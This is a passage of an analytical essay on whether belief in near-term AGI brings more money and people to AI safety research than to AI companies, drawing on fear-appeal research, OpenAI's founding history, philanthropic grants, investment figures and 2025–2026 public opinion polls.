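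The best reply is that organisations can give people something to do. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* reports that researchers still disagree about how well fear works, but that three meta-analyses support telling people how to cope with a threat. *From Emotion to Expression* (2026), which also reviews this research, finds that strong warnings with clear solutions change attitudes and behaviour more than weak or unclear ones. Witte cites a poll taken near two French nuclear power stations, in which 11% of people wanted information about the risk of an accident and 40% wanted to know about measures to protect the public if one happened. By this reasoning, a warning about AGI should come with a course to take, a job to apply for or a fund to give to.

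Much of this evidence comes from health campaigns, in which the person who acts gets most of the benefit. A smoker who quits lowers their own cancer risk, but a donor to AI safety barely changes their own risk, as the 5-cent example shows. So someone can know how to donate and still feel that donating will make no difference. The model also has no common scale for threat and ability to cope, which makes it easy to explain any result afterwards by saying that people had or had not passed the critical point. A fair test would have to measure how much people feel they can help before telling them that AGI is near.

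### Attention that fades

People who do respond to alarm may not keep it up for long. The economist Anthony Downs described a common pattern in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), using Americans' concern about the environment as the main example. Downs called it the issue-attention cycle:

1. A serious problem exists and some experts are worried, but the public pays little attention.
2. A dramatic event alarms people, who become enthusiastic about solving the problem quickly.
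3. They learn how much a solution would cost, and who would have to give something up.
4. Interest declines as some people become discouraged, others feel threatened by the cost and others get bored. By then another issue has often begun to attract attention.
5. The issue receives only occasional bursts of interest.

Downs expected this for problems that hurt only a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit many people or a powerful few, and are not inherently exciting. AI fits the first two conditions fairly well so far. Most voters have not suffered serious harm from it, and strict limits on its development would take some benefits away from investors and users. It fits the third badly because new models and incidents keep giving journalists something to write about. The one-week jump in AI's importance to voters that Shor measured in 2026 could be the start of lasting concern or the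 peak of a cycle.

Downs also gave the best reply, which is that agencies and programmes set up while the public is enthusiastic tend to survive after interest declines, and that an issue that has been through the cycle gets more attention on average than it did before. So even brief concern about AGI could matter. If a six-month scare leads a government to found a research institute with a ten-year budget, most of the money will arrive after the public has lost interest.

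A related idea, the "finite pool of worry", is that people can worry only so much, so worrying more about one thing makes them worry less about others. The psychologist Elke Weber discussed it in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006), citing research on Argentine farmers who worried less about politics as they worried more about the climate. If this is right, a recession or a war could reduce concern about AGI even if nobody changed their mind about when it would arrive.

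Later tests gave mixed results. *Declining Public Concern About Climate Change* (Scruggs and Benegal, 2012) linked the fall in concern after the 2008 financial crisis largely to the weak economy. The COVID-19 pandemic was a stronger test. *Effect of "Finite Pool of Worry" and COVID-19 on UK Climate Change Perceptions* (Evensen et al., 2021) found little sign that 1,858 UK residents, surveyed in April 2019 and again in June 2020, had become less concerned about the climate. *Examining Evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention Hypotheses* (Sisco et al., 2023) found that attention to the pandemic displaced attention to climate change, but that worry about one did not reduce worry about the other.

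A donor who is as worried about AI in December as in June may still never get round to giving if the December news is all about a war. Monthly donations and salaried jobs depend less on the news, because people do not have to decide again each month.

### Forecasts that miss

If 2030 passes without AGI, the public may stop listening to the people who warned of it. Grace fled an Oxford dormitory for so many fire alarms in quick succession that the last one caused little worry about fire. Repeated predictions of AGI could make the public less concerned in the same way, and opponents of regulation would have good reason to remind people of those predictions.

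This can happen even if the forecaster is not mistaken. In the simple model with an expected wait of five years, there is a 33% chance that AGI does not arrive within five years. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay compared this to rolling a 20-sided die until it lands on 1. The expected number of remaining rolls stays at 20 until the 1 comes up. Someone who says "about five years" every year may be entirely reasonable and still sound ridiculous by the sixth year.

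The field could also lose funding if AI progress slows around 2030. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has argued that the cost of the largest AI training runs grew about 300-fold in five years, from a few million dollars in 2020, and that another such rise would require a $500 billion run in 2030, more than technology companies could pay. He therefore expects progress to slow if AI has not transformed the economy by the end of the decade. A slowdown could lower the share prices of AI companies, which would reduce the wealth of many safety donors. Benjamin Todd has warned that people who had raised the alarm might look foolish at the same time.

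If AGI came later than expected, the damage might be limited. Researchers would have more time, even if they had less money. Organisations can revise a date without abandoning the work, as 80,000 Hours did. The head of Coefficient Giving's AI grantmaking did not cite public opinion as a reason for shorter timelines, so public ridicule of failed forecasts might have little effect on the field's largest funder. The risk is greater with politicians and new donors, who may remember a headline date of 2030 but not the probability attached to it. Forecasters can reduce this risk by publishing the chance that AGI comes later than their headline date.

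### What each argument predicts

A flat line in total donations would be consistent with every argument here, so testing them requires more specific evidence.

| Reason for inaction | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for others | People underestimate how many others are worried, and act more once they learn the true number | Learning what others think makes no difference |
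| Leaving it to others | Small donors give less after a large funder announces more | Small and large gifts rise together, even in years when donors did not get richer |
| Private saving | People who come to expect AGI soon save more and give less than similar people who do not | Their giving holds steady or rises |
| Fear without a remedy | News of short timelines increases action only among people who feel able to help | It increases action just as much among people who feel helpless |
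| Fading attention | Gifts and applications jump after an incident, then return to their old level within months | They settle at a higher level |
| Missed forecasts | Support falls after a well-known date passes, even while AI keeps improving | Support follows AI's progress and ignores the date |

Survey experiments can test the effect of fear most directly, by having only some participants read about short timelines. It takes years to see whether attention fades, so the best evidence on this comes from research budgets after earlier alarms.

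## The view that AI companies gain more than safety research does

Someone who believes that AGI is near can help safety research, but they can also buy shares in an AI company, work for one or start one. Critics of the industry argue that belief in near-term AGI attracts money and talent, but that most of both goes into building AI faster.

People who hold this view argue that an investor in the company that builds AGI keeps a share of the profits and doesn't have to care about AI's dangers, while a donor to safety research gets almost nothing back.

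A shorter timeline also raises the price an investor will pay for a stake in an AI company. Suppose the stake will be worth $1 trillion on the day AGI arrives, and the investor wants a return of 20% a year. If AGI has a constant yearly chance h of arriving, as in the donor model, the stake is worth h/(h + 0.2) of that today. With an expected wait of 30 years, this is one-seventh, or $143 billion. With a wait of 5 years, it is half, or $500 billion. This 3.5-fold rise is proportionally smaller than the sixfold rise in yearly giving by the committed donor with $100 million. But the donor gives an extra $17 million a year, while the stake gains $357 billion in value, which the company can raise money against.

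Investors also fund AI companies before they have products. An analysis by the venture capital firm Leonis Capital, published by the Chinese technology site 新浪科技 in *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026), argues that a breakthrough at an AI laboratory can reach paying customers in months rather than a decade. Leonis also found that investors may pay a higher price in one funding round because the previous round was popular. Charities rarely benefit this way, because donors tend to think a well-funded charity needs less help.

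### How worry about AI led to OpenAI

In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI. He therefore thought it would be good for someone other than Google, which owned the leading laboratory DeepMind, to develop it first. His email is the first in *OpenAI Email Archives*, a collection that became public largely through a lawsuit between the two men.

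Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" under a nonprofit, with safety as a main requirement. The board would have included Dustin Moskovitz, now the largest donor to AI safety. Altman also had a letter about regulation, which he suggested releasing only once the project was under way.

OpenAI launched as a nonprofit in December 2015. Its founders wrote that human-level AI could do society enormous good, and enormous damage if people built or used it incorrectly (OpenAI, 2015). Its backers had committed $1 billion, though they expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. Elon Musk had pushed for that figure because he thought $100 million would sound hopeless beside Google's spending. He put in $38 million in the first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). That was almost four times what he had earlier promised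 to the Future of Life Institute, which the World Economic Forum's *How can we ensure AI benefits humanity?* (2015) puts at $10 million.

The same worry helped OpenAI hire. When Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's recruits, OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000. Musk soon told it to offer more, because a DeepMind victory would be "really bad news". Even so, some recruits accepted less than they could earn elsewhere. In early 2016, one person who was close to joining was making $800,000 a year at Facebook, much of it in shares, while OpenAI's standard offer was $175,000 plus a bonus of about $125,000.

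By 2017 short timelines had become part of the case for more money at OpenAI. OpenAI (2024) published an email from that July in which its research director, Ilya Sutskever, wrote that in as little as four years, an overnight experiment with the right algorithm might have a real chance of producing AGI. He argued that to build safe AGI, OpenAI had to produce the best AI results every year, grow from 55 staff to 200 by 2020, and buy far more computing power. In March 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit company inside the nonprofit, with a cap on investors' returns. OpenAI chose which emails to publish while Musk was suing it, but these passages support the critics' argument more than OpenAI's defence.

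Musk claimed that OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit purpose, but the jury decided only that he had sued too late (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

It is harder to know what would have happened without worry about AI. One reader of the emails argued that OpenAI would never have launched without Musk, who feared an AGI under Google's control. Another replied that Musk would probably have found another reason to build AGI. Google and Facebook were already spending heavily on AI, so fear added a competitor to an existing industry. Musk added another, xAI, in 2023.

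### What the 2017 grant was for

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a funder of AI safety work, then joined OpenAI's backers. In *OpenAI General Support* (2017), it explained why it had recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to an organisation that mostly worked on making AI more capable. It expected to achieve more through a partnership with OpenAI than through the money itself. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and, with another director, oversee its work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and to encourage alignment research.

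Open Philanthropy also gave the chance of a short timeline as a reason to fund an AI developer. It thought that if transformative AI came within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any organisation that only worked on reducing risk. Later that year it recommended a grant to MIRI, which did only safety research. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* gives the sum as $3.75 million over three years, an eighth of the OpenAI grant.

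Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI was larger than all its other AI safety grants combined. Hoffman suspected that OpenAI mainly gained an endorsement as a safety venture. But the money was also substantial for OpenAI, compared with Musk's contribution of $38 million. Critics could also point to personal ties. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised it and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

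Whether the board seat made OpenAI safer is unclear. A commenter on *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?* recalled that Karnofsky encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but thought it hard to prove what any one director changes. The commenter also denied that the grant had created OpenAI, which was already more than a year old at the time. The grant is good evidence that belief in short timelines can lead funders to give safety money to an AI developer, but much weaker evidence that this money sped up AI.

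### Anthropic, Safe Superintelligence and the new laboratories

In 2021 a group of former OpenAI staff, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic with safety as a stated purpose. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025) reported that Microsoft and Nvidia had just announced $15 billion in new funding for the company. That is about eight times what the funders on Manifund's list together expect to give in 2026.

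Sutskever left OpenAI too, and in June 2024 founded Safe Superintelligence, which describes itself as having "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". Singh (2026), in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, puts its total funding at $8 billion, including $5 billion from Nvidia. Semafor's *Nvidia’s frothy bet on Safe Superintelligence* points out that the company has no product and that much of Nvidia's money will return to Nvidia through chip purchases.

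Safe Superintelligence's spending on safety is very hard to separate from its spending on capabilities. The company intends to advance AI's abilities while keeping safety ahead of them, and outsiders can't see how it divides its money. If a quarter of the $8 billion from investors went to safety research, that $2 billion would exceed the $1.85 billion from all the funders on Manifund's 2026 list. But the full $8 billion, more than four times the Manifund total, could all be going toward building more powerful AI.

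The company is one of many "neolabs", start-ups that do long-term AI research before they have much to sell. Counts of them depend heavily on the definition:

| Who counted | Laboratories | Money raised | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist, as reported by Singh | 29 | $23 billion | Two years |
| Radical Ventures, an investor in AI companies | More than 40 | $40 billion | Three years |
| Leonis Capital, as reported by 新浪科技 | 119 | $94.3 billion | Since 2024 |

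The funders on Manifund's list gave about $570 million in 2025, bringing the total for 2025 and 2026 to roughly $2.4 billion. Even The Economist's count is nearly ten times as large.

Not all of this money is evidence that investors think AGI is near. According to Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors*, many leading researchers think that systems like ChatGPT have reached a dead end and will never match human intelligence. An investor who agrees may back a neolab because they think AGI needs new ideas, which could take a long time to find. The neolabs are also a small part of the industry. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, describes the money, computing power and talent of the six it studied as a tiny fraction of what OpenAI and Anthropic have.

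### When safety funding doubles and still falls behind

Suppose donors spend $1 billion a year on safety research and companies spend $100 billion a year on capabilities. Suppose also that making AGI safe will take $20 billion of research and building it will take $2,000 billion. At these rates, each job will take 20 years.

Then the public and investors become convinced that AGI is near. Safety funding doubles to $2 billion a year, and capabilities spending rises to $250 billion, so safety's share of the total falls from 0.99% to 0.79%. The $20 billion of safety research required now takes only 10 years, but AGI arrives after 8, when donors have paid for $16 billion of it, so the field no longer finishes in time.

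The example assumes that each dollar buys the same amount of progress. But companies may run short of chips or electricity, which would slow AGI down, and safety researchers may run short of staff. The result would also reverse if capabilities spending rose by less than safety funding.

Growing belief in near-term AGI may have brought more money to AI companies than to safety research in 2026. AIAIAI.FYI's *How much money is going into AI* adds up private investment in AI and capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. Its 2026 figure assumes that the fourth quarter matches the third.

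| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Funders on Manifund's list | $0.57 billion | $1.85 billion |
| Investment in AI | $587 billion | $1,288 billion |
| Safety funding per $1,000 of investment | $0.96 | $1.44 |

On these figures, safety's share rose by half, the opposite of what the critics predict. But the 2026 safety total is partly a forecast. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is its allocation for all catastrophic risks, and the 2026 grants that Manifund could identify came to roughly $530 million by the start of November. Using that figure instead of the $1 billion, and leaving out the OpenAI Foundation's unpublished grants, safety gets $0.88 per $1,000, slightly less than in 2025. More grants will probably appear, so the true share may lie between the two estimates.

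In both years' ratios, the investment figures include data centres that serve ordinary customers, and the safety figures leave out the companies' own safety teams. It is uncertain whether the ratio rose or fell, but philanthropic safety funding is only around a tenth of one per cent of investment in AI.

### Competition for staff

Companies can also outbid nonprofits for people. *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race*, in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, reports that employees of EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI laboratory run by Stella Biderman, tripled or quadrupled their pay when companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hired them away.

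A pay gap that large could use up a large increase in donations. A nonprofit with $10 million a year for salaries can employ 50 researchers at $200,000 each. If it had to match a company paying three times as much, it could employ only 16. Its donors would have to triple their gifts to keep all 50. Most nonprofits do not try to match company pay, and rely on people who care enough about the work to earn less. A belief that AGI is near may strengthen that motive, but developers can appeal to it too, as OpenAI did with its early recruits.

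The neolabs add to the competition. Mint reports that they are drawing promising students out of universities. Ben Spector, for instance, took leave from a doctorate at Stanford, and Spector's lab, Flapping Airplanes, then raised $180 million. Foundations lose staff too. Michael Belinsky, who led the AI safety programme at Schmidt Sciences, left in July 2026 for the OpenAI Foundation. Schmidt Sciences, which is financed by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, had not named a successor four months later.

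Some people leave AI companies instead. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that the next year or two would be "crunch time for humanity". But these are individual cases, and EleutherAI's account covers only one nonprofit and doesn't give the number of people who left. They show that organizations compete for staff, but not whether safety nonprofits lose more people to companies than they gain.

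### What safety research gets from the companies

If a researcher leaves a nonprofit to join a company's safety team and the nonprofit fills their old post, the field gains a person. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* gives some evidence that this route matters. More than 80% of people who completed MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, work full-time in AI safety and security, and they make up a meaningful part of the safety staff at some of the largest companies.

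Safety teams at AI companies can study systthat outsiders cannot fully examine, and they can change a model before its release. But their employers choose what they study and publish. A result that would embarrass the company or help its competitors may never reach other researchers. So a move from a nonprofit to a company can increase the amount of safety research while reducing the amount everyone can use.

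Experience at an AI company can be valuable later. Someone who has trained large models knows which safety measures are practical and can tell a government or nonprofit when a company's excuses are weak. Coxon's warning made headlines partly because it came from inside Anthropic. But this benefit depends on people leaving, and high pay gives them a good reason to stay.

Companies also pay for outside research. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business back the UK's Alignment Project. In September 2026 Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers, committed $5 million to safety research. But company support can be short-lived. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, set up a safety fund of more than $10 million in 2023. By November it had announced no new recipients in 2026 and seemed to be winding the fund down. Companies often fund other causes too. The Next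 Web reports that Anthropic has committed $200 million to work with the Gates Foundation and $150 million to place 1,000 fellows in nonprofits, neither of which is mainly a safety research programme.

The companies' shareholders may matter more to safety research than the companies do. An investor who bought Anthropic shares early, as Moskovitz did, can later give the gains to safety research. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* cites an estimate that the listings of Anthropic and OpenAI will create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets for all causes. If even a small part of this reaches safety researchers, the industry's growth will have funded much of their work, though it will also have shortened the time they have to do it.

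### Donors who own shares in AI companies

Critics worry that donors who made their money at an AI company will favour that company, perhaps without meaning to. Suppose a donor owns $1 billion of shares and is considering a $5 million grant to a group that campaigns for strict limits on AI. If those limits cut the company's value by 10%, the donor would lose $100 million, or 20 times the grant. Even a donor who intends to give everything away would have $100 million less for other grants. Technical research that makes the company's products safer would cause no such loss, so shareholders may give more to it and less to campaigns for regulation or a pause.

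Organisations that depend on such donors may also hesitate to criticise the donors' companies. Having more donors does not solve this problem if founders, employees and corporate giving programmes all draw their money from the same few companies, as The Next Web points out. The conflict of interest is clearest at the OpenAI Foundation, which holds a large stake in OpenAI.

Coefficient Giving has tried to limit its own conflict of interest, because it wants its AI policy grants to be independent of any financial interest in the companies affected. On October 22, 2026, it announced that, by default, it and Good Ventures (Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation) will keep no stake in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in. They will donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, which reports that Coefficient plans to invest several hundred million dollars this way by the end of 2027.

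The policy removes the most direct conflict of interest, but indirect ones remain. Coefficient also makes large grants to the malaria charity, and might not need to give it as much if the shares did well. More importantly, the policy does not cover shares owned by other donors. Semafor describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic executives and expects it to handle much of the coming wave of gifts. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Semafor of companies that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves". Coefficient may find it harder to act on that view as more of its money comes from people who work at one of those companies.

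The Astralis Foundation, which funds AI safety work in Europe and Asia, refuses money from major AI companies, their employees, and governments and political parties active in AI policy. Its money comes from more than a dozen donors, none of them dominant. It planned to provide about $100 million in 2026, so a funder can grow fairly large under these rules. But that is only about 5% of the total on Manifund's list, and the rules prevent Astralis from accepting money from what may soon be the field's largest source of new funding.

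Owning AI shares does not always make a donor protective of the industry. Jaan Tallinn, who probably has a good deal of wealth invested in AI, lists speed limits, liability laws and off-switches for AI among the priorities for the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

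## Does believing AGI is near change what the public wants?

Most people neither own shares in an AI company nor run a foundation, but they can still help safety research by voting, campaigning, giving small sums or changing jobs. Belief in near-term AGI can lead more of them to help only if the belief is spreading and changes what they want. American polls from 2025 and 2026 show rising worry about AI but offer little evidence that people expect AGI sooner than they used to.

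### Have public timelines shortened?

The dates people give for AGI depend heavily on the question. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) surveyed 1,026 Swedes in 2024 about whether AI would lead to computers or robots that could do all types of jobs as well as humans. Only 28.4% thought it ever would, and their typical estimate was more than 20 years away. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that the American public expects general intelligence and superintelligence within two to five years. Its latest survey began only weeks after the Swedish one ended. The two countries may differ, but the Swedish question was also strict, since "all types of jobs" includes plumbing and nursing.

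Many people may not have a settled idea of what they are predicting. Among the Swedes, more people expected superintelligent machines beyond human control (33.9%) than expected machines that could merely match humans. Among the Americans, 17% believed that sentient AI already existed, though only 29% said they had ever had a conversation with a robot or an AI.

Polls that repeat the same question provide better evidence. The Center for Data Innovation (2024) published two years of British answers about human-level AI. In the United States, Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* covers how much voters expect AI to change their lives, and Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) covers jobs. The Straits Times' *More than half of the US says AI likely to harm them* (2026) reports another result from the same Quinnipiac survey. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence*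 (2026) covers AI's effect on the country over ten years.

| Belief | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could reach human level by the end of the 2030s (UK) | 49% (2023) | 47% (2024) | Center for Data Innovation |
| AI will change life "a lot" in the next few years (US voters) | 43% (2023) | 53% (March 2026) | Fox News |
| AI will reduce the number of jobs (US) | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March 2026) | Quinnipiac University Poll |
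| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (US) | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) | The Straits Times |
| AI will affect the US negatively over ten years (US) | 42% (early 2026) | 39% (mid-2026) | Annenberg Public Policy Center |

Only the British question is about human-level AI by a fixed date. The result fell by only two points, which could easily be chance. The later figure is also from 2024, before much of the progress that changed experts' minds.

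The ten-point rise in the Fox News poll may not mean that people expect AI to transform daily life sooner, because "the next few years" refers to a later period each time the question is asked. A voter who has always expected the change around 2029 might have said in 2023 that it would not happen in the next few years, and in 2026 that it would. The Quinnipiac questions don't mention a date. The answers show that Americans became gloomier about AI within a year, which can happen even if nobody's timeline shortens.

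People seem to think AI has become more capable. Gallup (2026) asked Americans in 2023 and 2026 to compare AI with people at tasks such as driving a car and giving medical advice. More of them now consider AI comparable, though they still think it does worse than people at every task Gallup asked about in both years. Some also expect large effects soon. According to King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest*, 56% of the British public agree with a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. The public may well expect AGI sooner than it did in 2024, but these polls don't show how much sooner.

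### Where the public and the experts differ

The Forecasting Research Institute puts the same precisely worded questions to experts, superforecasters and the public. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, it asked them about METR's time-horizon benchmark, which measures how many hours a human expert would need for the software tasks that AI can complete. In its next survey, described in its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the institute asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage.

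| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year AI completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Longest tasks completed with 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Chance of a major AI-driven harm event by 2050 | 62% | 70% | 35% |

The public's forecast for the end of 2026 proved too low before the survey closed. On May 8, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

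The public's two forecasts about software are also hard to reconcile. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey began, so 3 hours by December would be one doubling in about eight months. Going from 3 hours to 8 takes only 1.4 more doublings, but the public's median date for that was 2037, which implies about seven years per doubling. Some people may expect progress to stall. Others probably underestimate how quickly repeated doubling adds up. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) gives this common error as one reason the public responds weakly to warnings about AI.

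If AGI comes this century, the panel's experts gave a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039 and a 75% chance that it arrives by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. The Americans in Pauketat and colleagues' survey expected AGI decades earlier than the experts did, yet the public on the panel expected one step towards it seven years later than the experts did. Different people answered the two surveys, but the most likely explanation is that most people mean something much less demanding by "AGI" than the panel does. Someone who expects AGI in three years but thinks AI is a decade away from doing a day's programming does not share the belief that led Coefficient Giving's grantmakers to speed up.

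The experts also connect fast progress with danger. Their median estimate of the chance that an AI-related catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 is 2% if AI progresses slowly to 2030, and 10% if AI by 2030 can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. For people who reason this way, a shorter timeline is a reason to worry more about safety. The public is more pessimistic than experts about AI's overall effect on the country, but puts the probability of a major disaster at only about half the experts' figure, so other harms must account for much of the public's pessimism.

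### Telling people that transformative AI is near

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether a nearer date for transformative AI changes what people want. They randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected transformative AI to replace workers in a wide range of professions, from software engineers to nurses. The forecast date was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. The fourth group received no forecast.

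Everyone then estimated when machines would take over their own job and other people's, rated how worried they were about losing work, and gave their views on several policies. Psychological research on how people think about near and distant events gave Menon and Zhang some reason to expect a nearer threat to cause more alarm.

Believing AGI is near generally did not change what people wanted in Menon and Zhang's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (UC Merced, 2025). According to the abstract, shorter timelines did not increase concern about job loss or support for retraining workers, limiting automation or a universal basic income. Combined, the three groups that read a forecast were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but they did not want different policies.

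UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) adds that the forecasts did not meaningfully change people's estimates of when job losses would happen. Only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry by itself, perhaps because readers found it more believable than a warning about 2026. The article also says people were slightly more anxious after reading about shorter timelines, but the abstract reports no such general effect.

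With about 610 people in each group, chance alone could produce a gap of five or six percentage points between two groups on a policy that half the public supports. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large effect but weak evidence against a small one.

A bigger problem is that most readers do not seem to have believed the forecast. If it convinced one reader in ten, and half of those readers began to support more retraining, support in the whole group would rise by five points. Menon and Zhang could easily have missed a rise that small, even though the forecast had a very large effect on the people who believed it. Their results show how hard it is to shorten someone's timeline with a short text, but are much weaker evidence of what people want once they expect AGI soon.

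The policies were also mostly remedies for unemployment. The closest to safety funding was increased funding for AI research, but a participant who supported that may have wanted safer AI, more capable AI or simply more science. UC Merced describes policy preferences overall as essentially unchanged.

### What Americans wanted in 2026

By 2026 people had much more reason to take short timelines seriously than Menon and Zhang's participants did. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed the same 1,241 Americans in February or March and again in June or July. The share of all respondents who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65% to 68%, a change small enough to be chance. The share who opposed new data centres in their area rose from 49% to 61%.

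The survey could detect a large change of opinion, as it did on data centres, so views on regulation probably did not change much in those months. The data centre result also shows that practical concerns can change opinion quickly. Opponents of local data centres mainly cited electricity costs, water use and noise when Quinnipiac asked for their reasons, The Straits Times reported. These concerns do not depend on how soon AGI arrives.

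The second round of interviews ended on July 19, about two months before several current and former Anthropic employees publicly warned that AI could kill everyone. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) describes a mid-September Politico poll of 2,064 adults, in which 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Of all respondents, 48% wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted it to continue unabated, so at least 15% saw at least a moderate risk but did not choose a pause.

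A poll reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Very few wanted to stop AI completely, because most hoped for medical discoveries and thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. Respondents wanted AI to slow down, and more of them wanted the government to restrict it than to promote it.

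AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, published before the midterm elections, reported that 64% hold that view. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers.

The public appears to want what alignment researchers are working toward, which is keeping AI under human control, but voters can want that without wanting to pay for research. A pause or a strict licensing law would also appeal to someone worried about losing control of AI, and neither necessarily increases research funding. A pause could still help safety researchers by giving them more time.

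Concern about AI also crosses party lines more than most political issues do. In the Politico poll, 17% of people on both the right and the left thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to find out why AI has not become strongly polarising. A politician who wanted to fund safety research would therefore face less automatic opposition from the other party, but might win few votes by doing so.

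### Which warnings make people want to act

Trippenbach and colleagues looked for the messages most likely to turn concern into action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. On October 20 and 21, 2025, they surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

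Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk had the lowest score overall. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, but it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should talk about harms close to people's lives. They suggest this may be because people avoid reminders of death and struggle to relate to a danger that nobody has experienced. Most people can easily imagine losing a job or having a child who confides in a chatbot.

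The method only ranks the 18 messages against each other, so it doesn't measure how persuasive any of them was. A single message could also greatly affect a theme's score. The mental health theme would have scored around the middle without one message about an AI therapist, which lowered its score. Existential risk also had only three messages, and better ones might have scored higher. The test took place nearly a year before the warnings of September 2026, which may have made the danger easier to imagine.

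Even jobs, the winning theme, may not lead to much political action. People in focus groups cared deeply about jobs but often thought retraining was their own responsibility. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 58% of Americans expected AI to have a negative effect on jobs over the next ten years. In its earlier survey, only 29% were worried about losing their own job or some of their hours, although another 30% were not working.

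If campaigners mobilise people with messages about jobs and children, those people may ask for retraining schemes and rules for chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that governments will also deal with AI's larger dangers as AI becomes more important to voters. That is possible, but a government could satisfy most parents by restricting chatbots for children without funding any research on how to control more powerful systems.

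### From opinions to money and work

Menon and Zhang and Trippenbach and colleagues measured what people said they thought or might do. They did not record donations or job applications.

In various polls, around 60% of people have said they are concerned about losing control of AI. But searching the web takes slightly more effort than answering a poll, and Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement warning of extinction. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. Search trend figures are usually relative, so "near zero" can still mean many thousands of searches, but this pattern does not suggest that the public is eager to get involved.

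Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whose main fear was losing work to self-driving trucks, gave the AP one reason why worried people do nothing. Theusch said of AI more generally, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

Researchers could measure behaviour more directly by giving each participant $10, randomly choosing who reads a forecast of near-term AGI, and letting everyone keep the money or give some of it to a safety organisation. If 10% of the control group gave, the researchers would need about 3,800 people in each group to reliably detect a rise to 12%. Menon and Zhang had 2,440 participants in total. Pauketat and colleagues compared a nationally representative American sample with one from Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants, and found significant differences on 82% of their questions. People on Prolific had more experience with AI and saw less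 risk in it, so a message that works on them might not work on the American public.

Even a perfect experiment on the general public could miss the people who matter most to safety research. The United States has about 270 million adults. If another 10% of them became convinced that AGI is near, and one in 100,000 of those moved into safety research, the field would gain 270 people. A survey of 2,440 adults would almost certainly include none of them. A few new donors could be just as important and as hard to find in a poll.

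These people may also respond to different messages. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that members of the AI safety community are unusually able to think about their own deaths and still act effectively. If so, warning about extinction could be a good way to recruit a few hundred researchers even if it is the worst way to get a million signatures.

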